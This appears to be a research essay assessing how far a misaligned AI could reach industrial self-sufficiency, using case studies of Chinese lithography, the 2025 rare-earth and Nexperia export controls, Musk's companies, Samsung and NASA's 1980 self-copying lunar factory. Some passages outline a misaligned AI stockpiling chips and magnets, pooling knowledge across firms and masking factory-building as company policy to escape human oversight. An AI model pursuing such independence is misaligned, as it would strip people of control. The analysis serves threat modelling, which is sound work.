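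The main obstacle to a closed loop in China at an older chip generation is therefore its reliance on imported parts and chemicals, not volume. A million exposures would use perhaps 3,000 litres of photoresist, which a small chemical plant could make if it had the recipe and could keep the product pure enough. An AI could stockpile decades' worth of spare motors but not of photoresist, because most resists keep for only six months to a year. China's dependence on imported resist would become critical soon after a complete cutoff.

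An AI could also take the less demanding route of using the dry scanners that SMEE already makes. The older kinds of chips they produce cannot run large models, so the AI would need to keep its stock of modern chips until it had immersion machines it could maintain and replace.

### What automated engineering could change

AI might considerably shorten the time needed to develop chipmaking. AI Futures Project points out that EUV machines depend on millions of lines of code, which coding agents could already help to write. Better simulations could replace some physical tests, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster. TSMC's director responsible for EUV described his company and ASML as "one team", and an AI that controlled both the scanner maker and the chip factory could run them as one from the start. It would also avoid much of the secrecy and rivalry that hampered East Germany.

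Tests on real wafers would still take time. If a fraction p of a development programme consists of waiting for such tests, and AI makes everything else s times faster, a programme that once took T₀ years takes

T = T₀ [p + (1 − p)/s].

ASML took thirteen years to get from pre-commercial EUV machines to commercial production. If all the work except testing were ten times faster, this would take 3.6 years with testing at a fifth of the original time, and 10.7 years with testing at four-fifths. Nobody knows the actual fraction. Running many tests in parallel would reduce it, but each new design has to wait for the results of the last one, and a wafer may take months to pass through a factory.

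Practical knowledge is another limit, and the Chinese evidence on it is rather discouraging for an isolated AI. People in the Shenzhen project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without what the former ASML employees knew. About a hundred recent graduates take foreign components apart and try to reassemble them. China would hardly have needed to do this if published research and patents had been enough.

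An AI might pick up some of that knowledge through its ordinary work. If ASML, ZEISS and TSMC all used copies of the same model to diagnose faults and adjust machines, the model could eventually gain a range of skills that no single engineer has. Whether the copies could combine what they learned would depend on how the companies stored their records and how the developer trained new versions. Owners who wanted to keep the knowledge divided would have good reason to control its sharing as carefully as they control shipments of machines.

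Both states relied on people and goods from the countries that were trying to exclude them. East Germany used Toshiba and the Stasi's buyers, and China has used auctions, middlemen and former ASML staff. An AI could use the same channels until it broke openly with its suppliers. By then it would need to know how to make resists, lenses and replacement parts.

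## Robots and power equipment: what the 2025 export controls showed

An AI with a secure supply of chips would still need electricity, and robots to do its physical work. Robots and power equipment are much easier to make than an EUV scanner, and many countries make some of the parts. But in 2025 two trade disputes interrupted supplies of cheap magnets and simple chips, and car factories on several continents stopped within weeks. These disputes are unusually good evidence of what happens when a large industrial economy loses a small input.

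### What goes into a robot and a power system

An industrial robot is usually an arm with about six joints. Each joint has an electric motor, bearings, a brake, a sensor that measures the joint's angle, and a gearbox that turns the motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. A controller full of chips coordinates the joints. A humanoid robot has several times as many joints and carries a battery. The most compact motors use magnets made of neodymium, iron and boron. Neodymium is a rare earth, one of 17 chemically similar elements that are fairly plentiful in the ground but hard to separate from one another.

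A power system needs solar panels or turbines to generate electricity, transformers to change its voltage and cable to carry it. Systems that rely on sun or wind also need batteries.

| Part | Leading producing countries | How concentrated production is |
|---|---|---|
| Rare-earth magnets | China, Japan | China 94% |
| Precision gears for robots | Japan, China | Nabtesco of Japan claims about 60% for the joints of medium and large robots |
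| Precision bearings | Japan, Germany, Sweden, United States | Several large firms |
| Battery cells | China, South Korea, Japan | China over 75% |
| Solar panels | China | China over 80% at every stage |
| Wind turbines | China, Denmark, Germany, United States | China about 60% |
| Large gas turbines | United States, Germany, Japan | Three firms make most of them |
| Large transformers | China, South Korea, Germany, Japan | No dominant country, but waits of up to four years |
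| High-voltage cable | Italy, France, South Korea, Japan, China | No dominant country, but waits of two to three years |

The magnet figure is for 2024 and comes from the International Energy Agency's overview *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront*. That year China also mined 60% and refined 91% of the rare earths used in magnets. The waiting times and the shares for batteries, solar panels and wind turbines come from the agency's earlier estimates, which date from 2022 to 2025.

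A high market share gives a producer less power over its customers if the product lasts a long time. If China stopped exporting solar panels, other countries would find it hard to expand their solar power, but the panels they already had would generate electricity for decades.

### Magnets: the controls of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, as one of its responses to new American tariffs, China began to require licences for exports of seven of the heavier rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Officials issued licences slowly, and China's magnet exports fell by roughly 75% (Oman Observer's *China's rare earths are flowing again, but not freely*). The European Union gets 98% of its rare-earth magnets from China, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025).

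Ford's assembly plant in Chicago, which employed about 4,700 people, had stopped production by 13 May. Ford Authority (2025), citing the New York Times, reported that a supplier had run out of magnets for brakes, steering, power seats and fuel injectors. *Supply chain issue temporarily halts Ford assembly plant* (Ritenbaugh, 2025) reported that Ford mentioned only a supply chain disruption and said it had brought forward a week of planned downtime. The stoppage therefore cost Ford less than an unplanned one would have. But a month later Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, told an interviewer that the company had had to shut factories and that supply was "hand-to-mouth" (Fortune, 2025).

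Suzuki stopped making most versions of its Swift small car on 26 May, Just Auto reported, and expected a partial restart from 13 June. By 4 June, European parts makers had shut several production lines and plants, and their trade association, CLEPA, expected more closures as stocks ran down (*Urgent action needed*, 2025). But Volkswagen described its supply as stable.

The dates give a rough idea of how large the stocks were. If a buyer has enough magnets for S days and deliveries fall to a fraction r of normal, the stock lasts

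T = S / (1 − r)

days. Ford's plant had stopped by 39 days after the controls began. If its supplier's deliveries fell by 75% at once, the stock was about 29 days' worth, and with no deliveries at all it was 39. The same calculation gives 39 to 52 days for Suzuki. These figures include magnets already at sea when the controls began, so the warehouses may have held less. They also describe the companies that ran out first, which probably had smaller stocks than most.

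New suppliers did little to end the shortage. According to Fortune, CLEPA said European efforts to find other sources offered no short-term solution. The shortage eased mainly because Chinese officials approved more licences. *EU share of China's rare earth magnet shipments jumps in June* (Li, 2025) reports that China exported 3,188 tonnes of magnets that month, nearly half of them to the European Union. Magnets from outside China remained much more expensive.

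The magnets in a car's seats and wipers cost very little compared with the car. The IEA estimates that full enforcement of all the rare-earth controls China announced in 2025 would put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk, nearly half of it in the car industry. That figure is probably an upper limit on the damage, because companies would redesign some products and save the remaining magnets for their most valuable products. The IEA puts the net operating cost of a one-year reserve for all the exposed countries at only about $200 million.

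### The October controls and the truce

China announced much broader controls on 9 October 2025. They added five more rare earths and covered processing equipment and technology as well as materials. Companies outside China would also have needed Beijing's permission to export foreign-made goods containing more than 0.1% Chinese rare-earth material, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3's *China suspendă mai multe restricții în exportul de pământuri rare*. Other rules covered battery materials and synthetic industrial diamonds.

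China suspended the October controls for a year on 7 November, after presidents Trump and Xi met. They are therefore poor evidence of how well factories would cope with a wider cutoff. The suspension did not cover the April licensing rules.

Two days later China also suspended its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Gallium is used in power electronics and radio chips, and China produced 99% of it in 2024 (Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S*).

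Both suspensions were still temporary in late November 2026. According to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, China had extended the pause on the October controls to 10 January 2027. It had also extended the pause on the gallium ban to 27 January 2027 (VOA, *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals*, 2026). Exporters still needed licences, and sales to American military users remained illegal.

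### Nexperia: a company cut in two

Nexperia is a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, Wingtech. Its products are mostly simple diodes and transistors that cost a few cents each, and a car contains hundreds of them. Before the dispute, Nexperia generally made the wafers in Europe and sent them to Asia for packaging into finished chips. About 70% of its shipments came from one plant in Dongguan, southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026).

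The Dutch government took effective control of Nexperia in September 2025, citing economic security. China responded on 4 October by blocking exports of the finished chips, and carmakers soon ran short (Jacobs, in *Nexperia and Wingtech feud escalates, raising new fears of global chip disruptions*). Honda stopped its assembly plant in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October. China eased the block in early November, but Nexperia's European half had meanwhile stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant, which packaged most of its chips. The Chinese half had lost its usual source of wafers, and the European half could no longer rely on Dongguan, though it still had packaging capacity in Southeast Asia.

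Nexperia's Chinese unit found replacement wafers fairly quickly. In April 2026 a source close to the company said the Dongguan plant was running at 60–70% of its original capacity, using wafers from stockpiles, customers and Chinese factories (The Standard's *Nexperia's China unit nears fully local production of chips*). By August, less than eleven months after the cutoff, the unit claimed mass production on larger, 12-inch wafers (China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026)). The claim comes from the company and China Daily is a state newspaper, but it fits the other reports.

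The European half also tried to become independent. According to its Chinese opponents, it planned to spend $300 million on a plant in Malaysia and to move 90% of its sourcing outside China by mid-2026. In November 2026 it sued Wingtech and three other defendants for $2 billion, claiming they had set up a competing supply chain in China (Li (2026), in *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Each side accused the other of duplicating its factories. This gives some hope that people would notice an AI building a closed loop, but the two sides were already in open conflict and had reason to be suspicious.

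The recovery was quick because other Chinese companies already had wafer factories, trained staff and spare capacity. Nexperia's Chinese unit had to find new suppliers and test their wafers, but it did not have to recreate the technology. The wafer factories contain foreign machines, and the dispute did not test whether China could replace those machines. A single company can therefore replace a lost supplier in less than a year if it belongs to a larger economy that already has the missing industry, but an isolated company could not.

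### How long a missing part stays critical

The shortages stopped factories from making new cars, but cars and robots already in use kept working. In Cotra's terms for self-sufficiency, the shortages mainly threatened replacement and growth. An AI that lost its supply of magnets could keep its existing robots working for years, and could repair some of them with magnets from broken ones.

A misaligned AI could also stockpile magnets very cheaply. If a humanoid robot needs 4 kilograms of magnets, a million robots need 4,000 tonnes, which is about five and a half weeks of Chinese exports at the June 2025 rate. Unlike photoresist, magnets keep for decades if they stay dry and cool. Car companies held small stocks because storage costs money and deliveries had been reliable, but an AI that expected to break with its suppliers would have no reason to keep its stocks small.

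Substitutes are also available, although they take time to introduce. Ferrite magnets are mostly iron oxide and need no rare earths, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy as rare-earth magnets, so motors that use them are bigger and heavier. Induction motors need no permanent magnets. Many fixed machines could use either kind of motor, but the extra weight would be a bigger problem for a walking robot. An economy can also cut its use of rare earths, as Japan's government and manufacturers did in response to an earlier set of Chinese controls in 2010. Japan's demand is now 30% below its level that year.

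Rare-earth magnets are therefore a critical import for a few months or years, until designers can work around them. The same is probably true of most Nexperia chips, since many firms make similar ones and engineers can adapt a circuit to a slightly different part. Neither dispute is much evidence about inputs that have no substitute, such as the EUV scanner for the most advanced chips. In both cases, the affected companies could still buy everything else they needed. An AI cut off from all its suppliers would have to solve many of these problems at once, using the same engineers and test equipment for all of them.

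### China compared with the United States and its allies

China and the American-led bloc are the two fragments most likely to contain nearly everything a robot or power system needs. Treating either as a single fragment understates the AI's task, because many owners control its industries and the AI would have to control every owner it needed or secure their cooperation. The table shows what each could do now.

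| | China | United States and allies |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | Makes about a third of the world's industrial robots, but buys many of the best gears, bearings and sensors abroad | Japan, Germany and South Korea make robots and precision parts, but few magnets |
| Power | Makes panels, wind turbines, batteries, transformers and cable, but relies on foreign technology for the largest gas turbines | Make gas turbines, wind turbines, transformers and cable, but few solar wafers and little battery-grade graphite |
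| Materials | Refines most rare earths, graphite and gallium, but imports much of its iron and copper ore | Have large mines, especially in Australia, Canada and the United States, but refine few rare earths and almost no gallium |

China's position is the stronger of the two in power equipment. It could do without the largest gas turbines because it has coal plants, dams and solar panels. Its weakness in robots is harder to judge. Chinese brands supplied 195,000 of the 354,000 industrial robots installed in China in 2025, or 55% (Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026)). Their sales grew by 15%, but foreign brands' sales there grew by 27%, so the Chinese share fell slightly. Some foreign brands also build their robots in China, while Chinese brands use some imported parts. The 55% is therefore a poor measure of self-sufficiency, and no cutoff of robot parts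 has shown how quickly Chinese firms could replace them.

The United States is much weaker in robots and power equipment without its allies. It imports most of its robots from Japan and Europe, according to The Robot Report. FANUC, a Japanese robot maker, plans a $90 million site in Michigan for late 2027, but says only that the site would give it space to expand robot production if it chooses to (FANUC America, 2026). American companies also rely heavily on imports for large transformers, and only one American company makes the special steel used in transformer cores. Japan, South Korea and Europe can fill most of these gaps.

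Magnets are the bloc's most clearly documented gap. The IEA expects existing operations outside China and their planned expansions to meet about half of non-Chinese demand for mined magnet rare earths in 2035, a quarter of demand for refined ones, and well under a fifth of demand for magnets. Closing the gap would cost about $60 billion over a decade, far less than the estimates for a self-sufficient chip industry.

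Money alone would not close the gap quickly. Many of the machines that separate rare earths and make magnets have few suppliers outside China, and delivery can take several years. Companies also lack practical knowledge of how to separate the elements and meet industrial specifications. The IEA later found similar problems with other materials. For instance, refining gallium to very high purity depends on one or two specialised equipment makers. China's October 2025 controls covered some of the equipment and technology for processing rare earths, so enforcing them would have made it harder to build replacement plants.

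*China retains dominance of critical raw material production* (2026), a review by the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, reports that rare-earth refining outside China has increased but is still small in scale.

Yet the IEA's forecasts cover the demand of a whole consumer economy, including millions of electric cars. An AI that needed magnets only for robots could manage with far fewer. If the world makes very roughly 200,000 tonnes of these magnets a year, the 6% made outside China comes to 12,000 tonnes, enough for three million humanoid robots at 4 kilograms each. The magnet makers would still need refined rare earths from outside China, where there would be very little supply of the heavier ones, which help magnets withstand heat. But a bloc that stopped making cars would be much closer to self-sufficiency in magnets than its market share suggests.

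### How many robots the world makes

Factories installed over 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before, and the number in use reached 5 million (International Federation of Robotics, *Press Releases*, 2026). China installed about 354,000, the United States about 38,500 and Japan 36,200 (Exame, *China lidera instalação de robôs industriais com 354 mil novas unidades*, 2026). China overtook Japan as the largest maker of robots only in 2024, when its share of world production rose from a quarter to a third, according to New York Times figures cited by TechNode (2025).

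The number of robots in use grew by about 410,000, or 9%, in 2025. That was nearly 200,000 fewer than were installed, so factories must have retired the difference. At this rate the number in use would double in about eight years. Growth is far faster in Binder's model, where the United States alone has 20 million robots in about the fourth year. At the 2025 rate, the whole world would take 33 years to install that many.

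Humanoid production is still tiny by comparison. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoids worldwide in 2025, most of them Chinese. Sales of other professional service robots, such as warehouse vehicles, reached almost 250,000. An industrial arm bolted to the floor can weld or load a machine, but it cannot walk to a broken pump and repair it, so the number of robots in use, 5 million, is a poor guide to how many human workers they could replace.

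### Robots that build robots

FANUC's headquarters near Mount Fuji has the oldest well-known factory where robots build robots. Thousands of robots work there, and the company has made more than a million since the 1970s. According to the IFR, FANUC was making about 8,000 robots a month around the time it built its 750,000th, and had capacity for 11,000 a month.

The site makes components as well as finished robots. FANUC's *Introduction of Factories* describes separate plants for motors, controllers and amplifiers (the electronics that drive the motors), and others that machine, press, cast, mould and paint parts. Robots handle every stage of amplifier assembly, from mounting circuit boards to testing. In the robot factory, finished robots travel automatically to a test area, where they run continuously before inspection. The machining plants can run without people for long periods, including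 nights and weekends.

People still do some of the assembly. Workers and collaborative robots together assemble the heavy parts of FANUC's plastic-moulding and wire-cutting machines and work on the spindles of its drilling machines. The company describes the robots' work in more detail than the people's, and says little about who repairs the production lines, changes tools or sets up a new product. A plant that runs unattended over a weekend may still need people to come back on Monday and deal with whatever has failed.

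A copy of the factory would need much more than robots. If 4,000 robots worked there, a monthly output of 8,000 would replace them all in two weeks, but a second factory would also need buildings, machine tools, furnaces and electricity, as well as the purchased materials that go into each robot. FANUC's list includes no plant that makes semiconductors, magnets or bearings, or that produces metal from ore. If deliveries of one essential part stopped, the robots could continue production only until the stock ran out, however little human help they needed.

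Automation and closure are therefore separate measures. A workshop where people make every part by hand from local ore could have very high closure and no automation. FANUC's factories are highly automated, but each performs only some of the steps in a much larger loop. More robots on the assembly line would reduce the company's need for workers but not for suppliers. In mid-2026 FANUC reported record quarterly orders of ¥281.9 billion, up 37% from a year earlier, while supply bottlenecks held down its profits (Chiang 2026, *Fanuc raises fiscal 2026 outlook*).

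## One group of companies: the firms run by Elon Musk

Elon Musk's two main companies, Tesla and SpaceX, make AI models, batteries, robots, satellites and rockets, and they have begun to build a chip factory. Probably no other private group makes so many of the things an AI would need, so they are a good test of how close a group of companies can come to self-sufficiency.

### Who owns and controls the group

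SpaceX took over xAI, which develops the Grok models, on 2 February 2026. The share swap valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk merges money-losing xAI into SpaceX before mega IPO*. SpaceX sold shares to the public in June. Tesla, which makes cars, batteries and robots, is still a separate listed company.

Tesla and SpaceX may merge. Directors from both companies were negotiating in late November 2026 but had announced no agreement (IBTimes UK's *Tesla and SpaceX Appoint Merger Negotiators*). Both boards, committees of independent directors, and holders of half of all Tesla shares would have to approve a deal (IBTimes Australia's *Tesla and SpaceX Weigh Historic Merger as Independent Committees Study Deal*).

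Musk has 84% of the votes at SpaceX and 20% at Tesla, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Tesla's other shareholders therefore have more formal power than SpaceX's, but it has not always had much effect. In a 2025 vote on investing in xAI, abstentions and votes against outnumbered votes in favour, and Tesla invested $2 billion anyway (Antena 3's *Companiile lui Elon Musk, SpaceX și xAI, fuzionează*). Musk also told Tesla's investors that he saw xAI as an orchestra conductor for factories full of autonomous robots. If xAI took on that role, one family of models would run much of both SpaceX and Tesla, whether or not the two companies merged.

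### Chips: bought now, promised for 2028

The group buys its AI chips from other companies. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, describes two data centre complexes, Colossus and Colossus II, that together provided about one gigawatt of computing in early 2026. They run on Nvidia processors. SpaceX buys all its graphics processors through individual orders and has no long-term contracts with suppliers. Tesla designs the chips for its cars and robots, but Samsung and TSMC manufacture them. In 2025 Tesla agreed to buy $16.5 billion of chips from Samsung by the end of 2033.

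These purchases make the group dependent on its suppliers, but each delivery also adds to its stock. SpaceX's managers aim to have ten gigawatts of computing by the end of 2027 and are working with Nvidia to secure the processors, according to StatementDog's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp (SPCX) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*. If they succeeded, SpaceX would still have one gigawatt after nine-tenths of those chips had failed, so an AI with modest needs would have perhaps a decade or two to find another source of chips.

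The group is supposed to get its own chips from Terafab, a factory that Musk announced in March 2026. The American chipmaker Intel joined the project in April. In May, Electrek (2026) pointed out that the prospectus featured Terafab prominently although the partners had no binding terms. Construction began in Grimes County, Texas, in October, and the first phase will cost $16.8 billion, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). Tesla is also building a research centre near Austin. Terafab has not produced a chip, and the rest of the plan consists of targets.

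| Planned date | Target |
|---|---|
| May–June 2027 | First test chips, in Austin |
| By mid-2027 | Delivery of the first EUV scanner |
| Third quarter of 2028 | Volume production in Grimes County |
| 2032 | One million wafers a month |

Most of these dates come from L'Identità's *Terafab da 119 miliardi di dollari, la mega-fabbrica di chip*, which puts the cost of all four phases at $119 billion. The schedule looks very optimistic. A wafer can spend months in a factory, so the first test chips will have to be made without the scanner unless it arrives well before June. None of Musk's companies has run a chip factory, and a new advanced one usually takes up to five years to reach good yields, according to L'Identità. Intel is supposed to supply the missing experience.

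The 2032 target is even more ambitious. Terafab has told equipment suppliers that 700,000 of its planned million wafers a month would be for memory, according to a Nikkei report relayed by *1 тераватт вычислительных мощностей и 1 млн кремниевых пластин в месяц* (2026). That would match or exceed the current output of Samsung, which has made memory chips for more than forty years.

But an AI whose only goal was survival would not need Terafab to come close to this target. The isolated AI in the earlier example, with a million accelerators, needed about 12,000 wafers a year for replacement processors and memory. Terafab would make that many in about nine hours at its planned rate, and a pilot line making 1,000 a month could do it in a year. The research centre in Austin could therefore matter more to an AI's independence than the giant factory, even if Terafab failed as a business.

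Either site would still depend on outside suppliers. The plan puts mask-making, lithography, packaging and testing in one place, which the partners hope will let them develop a new chip in a few weeks instead of six to nine months, but it does not include making the lithography scanners. According to L'Identità, the partners are negotiating with ASML for up to a hundred scanners between 2027 and 2030, and have confidentiality agreements with several South Korean suppliers of materials and components. A hundred scanners would cost about €24 billion at ASML's recent average price.

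Even if Terafab succeeds, SpaceX expects to keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from others. It also warns investors that neither Tesla nor Intel has to stay in the project.

### Power, robots, materials and transport

SpaceX's data centres rely heavily on on-site gas turbines and large batteries, so they need less power from the public grid than most data centres do. Tesla makes the batteries and installed 46.7 gigawatt-hours of storage in 2025. It makes some of the cells itself and buys others from companies such as CATL in China and Panasonic in Japan. Other companies supply the turbines and the gas. The Grimes County site would also have its own gas power stations, but they would depend on someone else's pipeline. Solar panels would remove the need for fuel. Musk said in January 2026 that Tesla and SpaceX each hoped to build factories to make 100 gigawatts of solar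 cells a year, but that is only a plan.

The gap between targets and results is widest for robots. Musk had hoped Tesla would make about 5,000 Optimus humanoids in 2025, but Omdia attributed only about 150 of that year's humanoid shipments to Tesla. In January 2026 Musk said Tesla would stop making two of its car models and build robots instead. He also said Optimus was not yet doing a significant amount of work in Tesla's factories. The robot arms in those factories come from specialist makers such as FANUC and the German firm KUKA. China's controls on magnet exports also affected Optimus, and Musk said in April 2025 that Tesla was seeking an export licence for the magnets in the robot's arms.

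The group makes few of its own materials. Tesla has built a lithium refinery in Texas, which is unusual for a carmaker, but neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a steelworks or a copper mine. Tesla says in its annual reports that its products use thousands of parts from hundreds of suppliers, some of which are the only source for the parts they supply. SpaceX also says that it relies on only one or a few suppliers for important inputs to its rockets, satellites and data centres. It needs far more steel and propellant for Starship, its new giant rocket, and plans to make some of the propellant beside its launch sites.

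The group is strongest in rockets, but an industry on the ground has little use for them. SpaceX launched 170 times in 2025 and carried 2,213 tonnes into orbit. That was over 80% of the world total, but a single freight train can carry as much. The ore, steel and chemicals for a closed loop would have to travel by road, rail and sea, and the group relies on railways and ports owned by others. The group's satellites are more useful, because about 9,600 of them form a private communications network that could link distant factories.

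SpaceX also wants to put data centres in orbit from 2028, with up to a million satellites. They would have constant sunlight and be hard for police to reach. But SpaceX acknowledges that it could not easily repair the satellites, and that they would wear out before the computers they carried. An AI that moved into orbit would therefore need a steady supply of rockets and new chips, which could make it more dependent on factories on Earth.

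### Samsung has the chips and still buys the scanners

Samsung already has much of what Musk's companies have announced. It makes advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, and packages them. Sister companies in the wider Samsung group build chip factories, batteries and ships. Samsung also controls a South Korean robot maker, Rainbow Robotics, and its subsidiary SEMES makes some of its chipmaking equipment. A misaligned AI in charge of the Samsung group would start much closer to self-sufficient chip production than one in charge of Tesla and SpaceX, although it would have less computing power of its own and no rockets.

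Yet after half a century in the chip business, Samsung still buys its lithography machines. In 2012 it bought about 3% of ASML and helped pay for ASML's research on EUV, and it later sold the shares. Helping ASML was evidently a better use of money than competing with it, but Samsung might have chosen differently if someone had cut off its supply of ASML's machines.

### Counting what is missing

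By a coarse count, Tesla and SpaceX need nine groups of inputs that they cannot make in sufficient quantity or quality. Most would become critical imports after a complete break with suppliers, although stockpiles would delay the effect.

| Input | Main sources now | What the group makes or has announced |
|---|---|---|
| AI processors | Nvidia, TSMC, Samsung | Terafab |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Terafab |
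| Chipmaking machines | ASML and a few American and Japanese firms | No comparable plan |
| Wafers, photoresist and other chip materials | Mostly firms in Japan, Germany, Taiwan and South Korea | No comparable plan |
| Solar cells or gas turbines | Chinese cell makers; a few turbine makers | Solar cell factories |
| Battery cells and materials | CATL, Panasonic and others | Makes some cells and refines lithium |
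| Rare-earth magnets | China | Plans for car motors without rare earths |
| Bearings, robot arms and machine tools | Japan, Germany, China | Makes some parts for Optimus |
| Steel, copper and industrial chemicals | Many countries | No comparable plan |

If Terafab and the solar factories met all their targets, they would remove three rows. The group would also need more chipmaking machines and chip materials than it does today. Vertical integration often has this effect, because a company that stops buying a product and makes it instead has to buy the machines and materials to do so.

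The group could probably afford to build the kinds of factory it lacks. SpaceX invested $18.4 billion in the second quarter of 2026, almost $16 billion of it in AI computing, according to Fortune (2026). At that rate, it would take about 19 months to spend as much as the whole of Terafab is supposed to cost. A small steelworks, a magnet plant or a bearing factory would be cheap by comparison, and the group could hire people who know how to run one.

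Lithography is harder to bring in-house because the skills are so rare. Instead of copying ASML, SpaceX could try to buy it. SpaceX was worth nearly $2 trillion in October, according to a Morningstar estimate cited by IBTimes UK, so it might be able to pay in shares. The Dutch government, which took control of Nexperia for much less serious reasons, would almost certainly refuse. Even with ASML, SpaceX would still need ZEISS, TRUMPF and many of ASML's other suppliers. With enough money, Musk's firms can bring most of the nine inputs in-house within several years, but probably not chipmaking machines, and perhaps not all the materials that go with them.

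Shareholders also limit what a company spends on independence. SpaceX's shares fell by 6–8% after it announced its second-quarter spending, and it had $29 billion of debt in March. This restraint is weaker at SpaceX than at most companies, because Musk can outvote all the other shareholders. A misaligned AI there would have to persuade only Musk to approve a costly new factory, and he already wants to make more things in-house. SpaceX wrote in its prospectus that "the future of AI will be determined by the control of the physical stack". A proposal to make photoresist, which would prompt questions at an ordinary car company, would look like company policy at SpaceX, so people would be less likely to recognise it as a warning.

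### Why a firm is a weaker boundary than a state

A company could own every process in a closed loop and still not be self-sufficient in the way a state might be. It relies on its country for roads, ports, courts and police, and needs the government's permission for much of what it does. SpaceX cannot launch a rocket without a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration or run its satellite network without rights to radio frequencies. Terafab is to get its industrial water from a nearby reservoir.

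A firm's ownership of its factories depends on courts defending its claim to them. A government that decided the AI in charge was dangerous could close the gas pipeline, freeze the company's bank accounts or send police to the gate, without first identifying the company's critical imports. No higher authority can do this to a state, so a foreign government that wants to cut one off has to use a blockade or force.

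The law limits these powers. President Truman seized most of America's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike, and held them for nearly two months before the Supreme Court made him give them back. Courts would probably allow more in an emergency involving a hostile AI. A more practical difficulty is that officials would have to recognise the emergency in time, while the company's lawyers, and perhaps its AI, argued that there wasn't one.

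Governments may also be reluctant to act against a firm they need. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts, and Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the capsule that takes NASA's astronauts to the space station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. Officials then reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded that most were too important to cancel, the Wall Street Journal reported. An AI that ran such a company would gain some of this protection. The army might also defend its factories from foreign attack, and public money might help expand them. Governments usually prefer to help such companies. Texas, for example, has promised SpaceX a $30 million grant for Terafab, though this is a tiny share of the project's cost.

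Operating in several countries can protect a firm too. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, it could not control the company's plant in Dongguan, which found new suppliers. Tesla makes cars and batteries in China, so an American seizure would not automatically stop those factories. But a plant abroad gives another government something to seize, and a loop with stages in two countries breaks if either country closes its border. The proposed merger already faces this problem, since regulators may object to one company both depending on China, as Tesla does, and holding American defence contracts, as SpaceX does (Singh, in *SpaceX, Tesla set up teams of directors to negotiate possible merger*). An AI would need a complete loop in each of at least two countries to gain much security from operating internationally, and Musk's companies do not have a complete loop in any country.

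## A small self-copying factory: NASA's 1980 lunar design and its successors

Tesla and SpaceX grew by buying much of what they needed, and are now trying to make more of it themselves. Engineers can also pursue self-sufficiency by starting with a small factory whose main product is another factory. In the summer of 1980, NASA gathered engineers and academics at the University of Santa Clara in California, where one team designed such a factory for the Moon. If a factory that small worked on Earth, a medium-sized company could own all the production it needed to sustain itself, so dividing the economy among many owners would do little to keep a misaligned AI dependent on humans.

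### The 100-tonne seed

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a factory that would start as a 100-tonne "seed". Robots would take a year to unpack it into a disc 120 metres across. It would then make 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one copy.

Mining robots would dig soil from a ring-shaped pit around the factory. A chemical plant would separate the minerals and dissolve them in hydrofluoric acid to recover metals and silicon. Other machines would cast these materials into parts and trim them with lasers. Robots would then assemble the parts under a roof of solar cells.

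| Subsystem | Estimated mass (tonnes) |
|---|---|
| Chemical processing | 15.3–76.4 |
| Solar cells and their supports | 22 |
| Parts fabrication, without electronics | 0.1–20.4 |
| Paving robots | 12 |
| Assembly and repair robots, warehouse, vehicles | 6.1–7.2 |
| Mining robots | 4.4 |
| Central computer | 2.2 |
| Navigation beacons | 1 |
| Total | 63–146 |

These totals leave out the electronics plant, which is listed at 3 tonnes in the study's main table and 7 tonnes in an appendix. The factory would need between 0.47 and 11.5 megawatts, with 1.7 as the working figure.

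The team assumed both the 100-tonne mass and the one-year copying time. It picked 100 tonnes partly because four Apollo missions could have landed roughly that much, and partly because the figure lay between earlier estimates for other designs. It then checked that the subsystems could plausibly fit within that mass. Because the team chose the copying time, it lends little support to Binder's similar calculation that an automated American economy could double in 1.2 years.

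Many of the factory's subsystems could not be made much smaller without a new design. David Criswell, a space physicist who studied ways to process lunar materials, told the team that the acid plant would stop scaling down smoothly at about one tonne, and the design already used two plants of 1.25 tonnes each.

The factory's computer would have had about 34 gigabytes of memory. The language model OPT-175B needs about 350 gigabytes just to store its parameters at 16 bits each. Even if the factory had copied itself perfectly, it could not have run a large AI model, so it would not have been enough to keep such an AI running without humans.

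### How the team estimated closure

The team's only detailed closure figures are for chemical elements. For each element n, it calculated how many kilograms of lunar soil the factory must process to obtain what one kilogram of new factory contains:

R_n = O_n / (E_n I_n).

O_n is the element's share of the finished factory, I_n is its share of the soil, and E_n is the fraction the chemical plant recovers, which the team set at 0.93. An element that makes up 1% of the factory and 0.1% of the soil would require about 11 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory. If the plant extracts every element from the same soil, the element that is scarcest relative to the factory's needs determines how much soil it has to dig.

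The team considered three compositions for the factory. In all three, processing 2 to 14 kilograms of soil per kilogram of factory supplied over 90% of the mass. Supplying all of it, or full closure, took 45 kilograms of soil with a simplified set of 18 elements, 1,631 with a 28-element mixture based on American consumption, and 2,984 with 84 elements. Using fewer elements therefore helped closure far more than better mining could have. An earlier design that extracted 84 elements from asteroids would have needed 500 years to copy itself.

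The team assumed in its detailed budget that each kilogram of new factory would take 40 kilograms of soil, or 4,000 tonnes a year. Hydrogen was the element with the least to spare. At a typical concentration of 0.005%, that much soil contains 200 kilograms of hydrogen, and the planned chemicals would use 95% of it, so a serious leak could have stopped the factory.

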